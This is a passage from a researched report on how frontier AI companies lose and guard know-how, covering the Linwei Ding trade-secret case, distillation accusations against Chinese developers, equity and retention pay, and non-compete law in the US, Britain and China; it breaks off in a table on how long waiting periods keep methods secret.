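Google logged file transfers from its network and used a system meant to catch suspicious ones. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

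About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer for roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded another company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing clusters of AI chips. In November he sent Zhisuan's chat group a document that cited experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

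In December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

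Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before his flight.

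Google took 19 months to discover the first uploads, even though it had the logs. It checked them only after Ding had pitched his company in public. Google might never have found out about a thief who stayed quieter.

Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

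On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme and to Zhisuan's plans to sell to state bodies. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. He saw only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

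Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

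In October the US government also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that had accepted Zhisuan into its programme, and on three of MiraclePlus's investment vehicles. As China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains, the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It doesn't require a link to a foreign state, the point on which the espionage case had failed.

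### Other criminal cases

The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the February 2026 indictment of three engineers over secrets from Google and other companies. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of Google files, including secrets about processor security, to a messaging platform. After Google detected this in August 2023 and cut off her access, she claimed in a signed affidavit that she had shared nothing outside the company.

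Ghandali and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, then allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of screens of confidential information from Google and from his employer. The night before they flew to Iran that December, she took about 24 photographs of his work screen. Photographing a screen leaves no trace in a company's network logs, which may be why the TSMC engineers did it too.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports a conspiracy to steal semiconductor design data. The defendant was sentenced to time already served.

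| Defendant | Subject of the secrets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | Guilty plea; 18 months, then a pardon |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI data centres | Theft convictions; one year minus a day; appeal pending |
| Chen Li-ming | TSMC's 2-nanometre process | Conviction; ten years; open to appeal |
| Israeli citizen in Arizona | Semiconductor design | Guilty plea; time served |
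| Samaneh Ghandali and two others | Processor security and cryptography | Charged in February 2026 |

None of these cases is about the theft of a frontier model's weights or an unpublished training algorithm. Chip designs and data-centre documents come in large files with clear owners, so their theft is easier to prove in court than that of a training technique shared in conversation.

### Intrusion by outsiders

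An intruder can copy code, weights, the logs of AI agents and anything else staff have written down. In the best-documented intrusion at a frontier AI company, reported by the New York Times in July 2024, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

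Security specialists worry most about states. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts helped to rank the field's needs for *AI Security Priorities*. The most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. The ranking measures concern and is weak evidence of how often such thefts happen. Three of the paper's twelve authors also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, though RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

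### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

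Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. L falls towards zero as the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. If the questions are varied enough, the student also gets better at similar questions that were not in its training data.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Those answers don't reveal the teacher's mix of training data, the design of its network, what engineers did when the loss jumped, or which runs failed. The student's developer also has to start with a model that already handles language well, and must either train one or use one that someone else has published. Distillation therefore helps a developer catch up in the abilities its questions cover, but doesn't show it how to build the next frontier model.

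The teacher model's answers do reveal some information about method. Answers that include reasoning steps show how the teacher breaks down a problem, and a developer can also use the teacher to grade the student model's work. According to its report on R1, DeepSeek used a modest amount of data, about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, to make smaller open models much better at mathematics and programming.

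Accusations that DeepSeek had done the same with American models go back to 2024. That year, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. When R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists the figures for each company.

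| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding as an agent, coordinating tools |

These amounts are tiny compared with the text used in a model's main training. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek's own exchanges would come to about 0.001%. Such data could not replace the main training, but the R1 experiment suggests it could still help substantially in the later stages.

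Anthropic accuses the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. It acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic's attribution, because it holds the account records.

The US government has since made similar accusations. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies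 had extracted billions of tokens since 2024.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. That may fairly describe how the companies add particular skills, but it is less convincing for model development as a whole, because a few billion tokens are too few to train a base model.

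China's government rejects the accusations. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, the Ministry of Commerce said they had no actual evidence. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full reply. The ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. It also pointed to the short time between American releases and the Chinese models that follow them. That makes it unlikely that a developer copied the newest American model, but it could still have learned from an earlier one. China's foreign ministry also dismissed the September advisory, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

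### How fast do secrets spread?

Industrial secrets leaked quickly long before AI. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms, found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. The channels included staff who changed jobs, informal talk among engineers, professional meetings, suppliers and customers. AI companies' secrets can leak through the same channels, and also through distillation.

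Followers in AI are now closer than that. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14. After Kimi K3 appeared, DW described China as "just a few months" behind. These figures measure how long a follower takes to match a model's abilities, not how long a secret lasts. A rival may match those abilities using its own method, or know the leader's method for months before it has enough chips to use it.

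It is harder to establish how much espionage contributes, because thieves rarely disclose what they took. But East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept records of the information its informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson compared these records with the gap between East and West Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the espionage.

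A relatively small number of high-quality reports produced most of the benefit, and industries already close to the West German frontier gained the most. If AI works similarly, which files a thief takes matters more than how many, and a capable rival gains more than a beginner. But East Germany's industries were cut off from much of Western technology, while Chinese AI developers can read published research and download open models, so stolen information may add less to what they already have.

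Undetected theft distorts all the estimates for AI. Each conviction could represent two thefts or twenty, depending on whether investigators catch half of all thieves or one in twenty, and nobody knows the true rate. The thieves they catch are probably clumsier than the rest, so their methods are a poor guide to what a skilled intelligence service would do. Unnoticed theft is also already reflected in the gap of a few months between leaders and followers, where it looks like the followers' own progress. Glitz and Meyersson could avoid this problem because they had East Germany's own records of its thefts, which opened only after the state had collapsed.

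## How do companies use pay to keep researchers?

An AI company cannot sue departing engineers for using their general skill elsewhere, but it can make leaving expensive, mainly by granting shares that staff forfeit if they go too soon. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The Journal later reported that this pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees.

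### Shares that vest over time

A share grant is a promise of shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments on set dates, usually over four years. Anyone who leaves keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Many start-ups also set a one-year cliff. Nothing vests for the first twelve months, and then the first quarter of the grant vests at once, as Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains.

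Suppose an engineer joins with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years. The first three columns of figures use the original share price.

| Leaves after | Keeps, with a one-year cliff | Keeps, without a cliff | Forfeits, without a cliff | Forfeits, without a cliff, if the shares have tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Nothing | $833,000 | $3.17 million | $9.5 million |
| 2 years | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $6 million |
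| 3½ years | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |

If the shares have tripled after two years, a rival has to offer this engineer $6 million just to replace the forfeited shares. That is a lot for one hire, but doing the same for sixteen such engineers would cost $96 million, less than the value of one of Amodei's "$100 million secrets".

A stock grant gives an employee less reason to stay as it vests, so companies commonly add further grants. A rising share price both strengthens and weakens the incentive to stay. If the price triples, so does the value of the unvested shares an engineer would forfeit by leaving, but $2 million in vested shares also becomes $6 million, which may be enough to retire on or to start a company.

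OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new employees must work before they receive any shares, from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. xAI made a similar change in the summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. Without a cliff, they need not fear losing their jobs just before they receive their first shares.

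OpenAI removed the vesting cliff even though it was a way of keeping staff. Carta suggests that the company was more worried about missing out on a good researcher than about someone leaving with a large sum after six months. But this puts know-how at risk, because six months is plenty of time to learn an unpublished training method, and a new hire can now leave with both the method and a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of shares.

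### Meta's hiring campaign

In the summer of 2025 Meta set out to recruit researchers from other companies for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers personally to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. The best-known figures for the size of these offers come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and from reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

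| Offer | Who gave the figure | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses of $100 million for OpenAI staff | Altman, on a podcast | A rival's claim, which Meta disputed |
| About $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | New York Times | Press report; Deitke joined Meta |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab | Wall Street Journal | Press report, which Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous" |
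| Tens of millions of dollars in some packages from Meta, Google, Anthropic and xAI | Wall Street Journal, cited by People Matters | Press report |

Altman had a motive to make Meta's offers sound extravagant. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that such sums weren't signing bonuses and that only a few senior recruits could expect them. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of the three had received $100 million for signing. The Tulloch figure assumed top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. The lower figure that People Matters repeats from the Journal is easier to believe, and would still be many times the $4 million in the example above.

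Companies can make a counter-offer, which is a raise for an employee who has an offer from a rival. Bosworth told CNBC that OpenAI was making counter-offers, which Altman had "neglected to mention". Companies can also pay a retention bonus, which employees receive only if they stay until a set date. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers one-time awards, some worth millions of dollars, paid quarterly over two years. Spreading out the payments gives people a reason to stay for the next one.

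Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Matching can also become expensive. If a rival offers $50 million to one of a hundred equally good researchers, matching that offer costs $50 million, but paying all hundred the same would cost $5 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI's total stock compensation for 2025. Paying only the one would give the other ninety-nine a reason to seek outside offers.

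### Selling the shares

A researcher at a private company may own valuable shares but have no easy way to sell them. Staff at Meta or Google can sell their shares on the stock market as soon as they vest, which gives those companies an advantage in hiring. Private companies therefore arrange sales in which investors buy shares from staff. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, Reuters reported. Such sales remove one reason for staff to leave, though the money also makes it easier for them to quit.

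A stock-market listing does the same on a larger scale. Anthropic listed on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had provided for some existing shareholders to sell in the offering. Most other holders were under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing, which keeps heavy selling from pushing down the price.

Anthropic let its staff sell some of their shares on the first day of trading but kept most of them locked up. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares that day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $28 billion at the closing price two days later, $88.30. The filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing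 Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Other restricted shares can be sold in four batches between 15 December and 2 February, and about 1.7 billion more after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

A lock-up does little to keep employees, because only vesting makes their shares depend on staying in the job. The first-day release also covered former employees, so an engineer who resigned before the listing could be eligible to sell alongside one who stayed. A lock-up may still delay a departure if the engineer needs cash from the shares to start a company.

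It also exposes staff to a fall in the share price. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in the chip company Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its own listing, which hurt employees who had kept their shares. A fall also gives staff with unvested shares less reason to stay. If the price in the earlier example halved instead of tripling, a rival could replace the engineer's unvested shares after two years for $1 million.

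On the day Anthropic went public, Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that the listing would make many employees millionaires, if not billionaires. As of early December, it is too soon to know how many will leave.

### Buying a team through a licence

Hiring researchers one at a time can break up a group whose members know how to work together. Since 2024, large companies have hired much of a start-up's team at once without buying the start-up. They pay to license the start-up's technology and offer jobs to its founders and leading researchers. The start-up uses the fee to pay its investors and continues with its remaining staff.

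| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and some of the researchers |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and part of the research team |

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its new superintelligence unit.

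These prices are hard to explain by the licences alone. Google already had language models and programming tools, and its licence to Windsurf's technology was non-exclusive. Much of the money presumably bought the team's know-how and its willingness to move together. Britain's competition authority took a similar view of the Inflection deal. It decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the team, together with the licence, could count as a merger, though it cleared the deal.

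Staff the buyer doesn't hire can lose out, because they hold shares in a company that has just lost its leaders. After Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the business. Cognition waived the remaining employees' vesting cliffs for work they had already done, presumably because they now had good reason to leave too.

The buyer gets a permanent licence, but the people it hires can leave. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-founder of Character.AI, returned to Google in the $2.7 billion deal of 2024 and became joint leader of its Gemini models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later, as the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 recounts in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Google had his work on Gemini in the meantime, so the money wasn't wasted. But Shazeer now knows how Google built Gemini, and OpenAI did not have to buy a start-up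 to hire him.

### What companies tell investors

Public companies must tell investors what could damage the business, and they usually list the loss of key staff. Meta says in its annual reports that it depends on Zuckerberg and other key personnel, and that its own staff custom-built many of its key systems. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns that it could lose a competitive advantage if its trade secrets got out. These warnings are weak evidence of how much any one person matters, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

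Anthropic's filing devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. Anthropic also says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, which may in time make it less dependent on its engineers.

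The same documents show how Anthropic can afford such high pay. Its revenue per employee was $6.6 million, compared with $7.2 million at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The calculation divides the latest twelve months' revenue by the most recently reported annual headcount, which probably overstates the figure for a company that is hiring fast. Anthropic also said that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. Some outside experts told Axios that much of this was distillation, which paying researchers more cannot prevent.

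### Do well-paid researchers stay?

Two firms have published figures that allow a comparison between companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured the share of new hires still at each company after two years (Dataconomy, *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs*, 2025). Zeki, which tracks technical staff, counted how many researchers and advanced engineers joined each company for every one who left (Fortune, 2026).

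| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire published its retention figures in May 2025, before most of Meta's campaign, so they can't show whether the largest offers worked. The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to support a firm conclusion. If Anthropic's figure came from 200 hires, chance alone could move it by five or six points in either direction. Non-competes may also have kept some DeepMind staff from leaving. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to assess because both were still fairly small and young.

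Hires per departure is a poor measure of loyalty because it depends so much on growth. If two companies with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 in a year, both have lost a tenth of their staff. But if one hires 200 people and the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2, which could reflect slower hiring as well as more departures.

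Figures on where people go are more useful. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's report, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% took what they knew to a direct competitor. SignalFire had found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse, according to Fortune (2025). Larger companies have more people to lose, which may explain part of those ratios, but probably not most of an eightfold difference.

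Anthropic has since grown so fast that its old retention rate covers few of its current staff. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Fast hiring alone could explain this, since a company that doubled its staff every nine months would have the same median even if nobody resigned. If his estimate is right, about half of Anthropic's employees are too new to have reached a one-year vesting cliff or the two years over which SignalFire measures retention.

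Individual cases show that a very large package can fail. Wired reported in August 2025 that two researchers who had left OpenAI for Meta's superintelligence unit went back within about a month. Google lost John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, and Shazeer in the same week in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year, even though founders usually hold some of the largest stakes in a start-up. These cases are a skewed sample, because the press reports the moves of famous researchers but not the decisions of researchers who take a retention bonus and stay.

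### Money or mission?

Amodei says that Anthropic's staff have mostly stayed even though the company has not matched rivals' offers, and many people in the industry credit its mission and the quality of its researchers. Some evidence supports this explanation. According to 钛媒体, Shazeer first left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped to build, which more pay would not have solved. Kahn (2026) reported in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* that DeepMind lost researchers when its models had slipped from the top of the leaderboards and it was releasing them more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers may want to work where the best models are being built.

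Executives' accounts are less reliable. In June 2025 Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within weeks Meta had hired several of its researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new unit. Tulloch reportedly turned down a very large package from Meta that summer but joined the company in October. Deitke reportedly refused about $125 million before accepting twice as much, so the size of the offer did matter to at least some people.

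The larger problem is that staying at Anthropic was also a very good investment. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, shortly before Meta's campaign. At the listing price, its 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or 18 times as much. Anthropic had issued new shares since then, so an employee's stake grew by less than that, but someone who turned down Meta may still have ended up richer by staying. Staff could not have known how far the price would rise, but if they expected even part of the increase, their decision to stay is evidence for both explanations.

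Amodei seems to doubt that everyone stays for the mission. He has warned staff that more and more people are joining for the money, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), another Chinese report. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company divided between true believers and people hoping to profit from the listing. The two groups have been hard to tell apart while neither could sell its shares. As the lock-ups end, the number of people who stay after selling will be better evidence of whether the mission keeps them than any retention rate so far.

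## What limits who may work for whom?

Pay and a sense of mission give engineers reasons to stay. Employers can also use contracts to delay engineers who want to leave, though their power to do so depends mostly on where the engineer works. A company hiring from a rival may want to screen recruits for foreign ties, and it has to avoid taking in the rival's secrets.

### Terms that delay a move

A non-compete bars a departing employee from working for a rival, or founding one, for a set time after the job ends. Garden leave applies during the notice period, when an employee who has resigned is kept away from the office and its computers and cannot start another job until the notice runs out. The employer pays a salary for no work so that the employee's knowledge goes out of date. Northridge Law's *Proposals for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* describes long notice with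 garden leave as the obvious substitute if Britain restricts non-competes.

A non-solicitation term lets people join a rival but forbids them to recruit their former colleagues or approach their former customers. In AI, the ban on recruiting colleagues matters more, because much of the know-how is shared across teams.

Companies can also agree not to hire each other's staff, who never sign these no-hire agreements and may not know about them. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar for promising not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, and in 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel agreed to pay $415 million, or about $6,500 per person before lawyers' fees. Since 2016 American prosecutors have treated a no-hire agreement as a possible crime if it isn't part of a legitimate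 collaboration between the companies. Such an agreement would have saved AI companies a lot of money when Meta began its hiring campaign in 2025, so the ban is probably one reason AI researchers are paid so much.

### California and the rest of the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where non-compete agreements are almost always unenforceable. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a rule that dates from 1872, voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to make an exception even for narrow restraints on employees, and in 2018 an appeals court struck down a term that stopped departing staff from recruiting colleagues. Since 2024 the rule has also covered contracts signed in other states.

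The main exception allows someone who sells a business to promise the buyer not to compete with it. A company that buys a start-up outright can therefore hold the founders to such a promise. A company that only licenses the technology and hires the team, as Google did with Character.AI, may have no such promise to enforce if a founder leaves for a rival, as Noam Shazeer did.

California's courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge bar someone from a job they could hardly do without using a former employer's secrets. Some other states accept it. In 1995, a federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at a rival drinks company for several months.

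The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in April 2024. A court in Texas blocked the rule that August, holding that the FTC had no authority to issue it. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop their appeal, according to Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*. They removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Scraps Non-Compete Ban* (2026). The FTC now pursues individual employers instead, and the law firm Steptoe cites Gateway Services, a pet-cremation company, as an example.

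That leaves the matter to the states, which have moved in opposite directions. Minnesota banned new non-competes in 2023, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers bind well-paid staff to non-competes for up to four years. An AI company based in California could therefore use them for staff in a Florida office but not at its headquarters, though a California court might refuse to enforce the contract if an employee moved to California.

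### Google DeepMind and British law

Google DeepMind is based in London, where courts enforce some non-competes. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that a clause is enforceable only if the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area. No statute limits how long a non-compete can last.

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind has used that freedom to keep some staff, especially those working on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months after they resign, and that some senior researchers spend a full year on paid garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes. Google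 defended the terms as standard. These accounts come from the press and former employees, and no one outside the company knows how many people have such contracts.

The terms haven't stopped DeepMind's staff from joining competitors, which is where most recent leavers went, according to Zeki's figures. Some of them worked in California, and others may have waited until the terms expired. Fortune reported that Zeki's researchers also noted that departures rose as DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research, which may have made it less attractive to people who care about publishing. The rules may therefore have driven away some of the staff DeepMind was trying to keep.

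Britain's Conservative government consulted on reforming non-compete clauses in 2020 and announced in May 2023 that it would cap them at three months, but it lost power in 2024 without legislating, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In November 2025, under the Labour government, the Department for Business and Trade published its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. About five million workers, or 26% of the workforce, have a non-compete, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Is the government going to ban non-compete clauses?*. The government cited data suggesting that 71% of the clauses last longer than three months.

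Britain could ban non-compete clauses completely or only below a salary threshold, which Global Workplace Insider (2025) reports the government suggested setting at £125,140. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), prefers a ban below a threshold and a limit on the clauses' length above it. Most researchers at a frontier AI company presumably earn more than £125,140, so the limit on length would matter far more to them than the ban. Australia's government has also proposed a ban that exempts high earners. Its assistant minister for productivity, Leigh (2026, *Transcript*), told a radio interviewer that it would cover people earning less than A$190,100 a year, or nine workers in ten.

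British AI start-ups want more limits on non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reports that 22 founders and executives, including the heads of ElevenLabs and Synthesia, published a letter demanding them on 29 September 2026. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, former DeepMind staff founded Inherent Labs, the start-up behind the letter. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, but *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) notes that he gave no details of its contents.

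Banks and hedge funds oppose restricting non-compete clauses, which they say protect their intellectual property and client relationships. Some hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*. Lawyers in the City of London already have alternatives in mind, and Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that firms will turn to garden leave, as the founders' letter had warned. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will also look at long notice periods. The autumn Budget did little to clarify the plans for employers, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

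### China's paid non-competes and travel limits

China's Labour Contract Law allows employers to impose non-competes only on senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, for at most two years. The employer must pay them every month while the restriction lasts. If the contract doesn't specify an amount, the courts' default is 30% of the employee's average pay over the previous year, which is much cheaper for the employer than British garden leave on full salary.

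Some restrictions on Chinese AI staff apply even to people who haven't resigned. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some research staff's passports so they could not travel abroad freely. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal confidential information. Neither report established how many people were affected. Travel limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit or question engineers, but don't stop engineers from moving between Chinese companies.

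### How much does a wait protect?

A secret may get out by other routes while someone who knows it waits to start a new job. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a company's remaining secret methods become known elsewhere every six months. The share still secret after *t* months is then 0.5 to the power of *t*/6.

| Wait before joining a rival | Where that length applies | Share of methods still secret |
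|---|---|---|
| None | California | 100% |
| 3 months | Limit that Britain's government has suggested | 71% |
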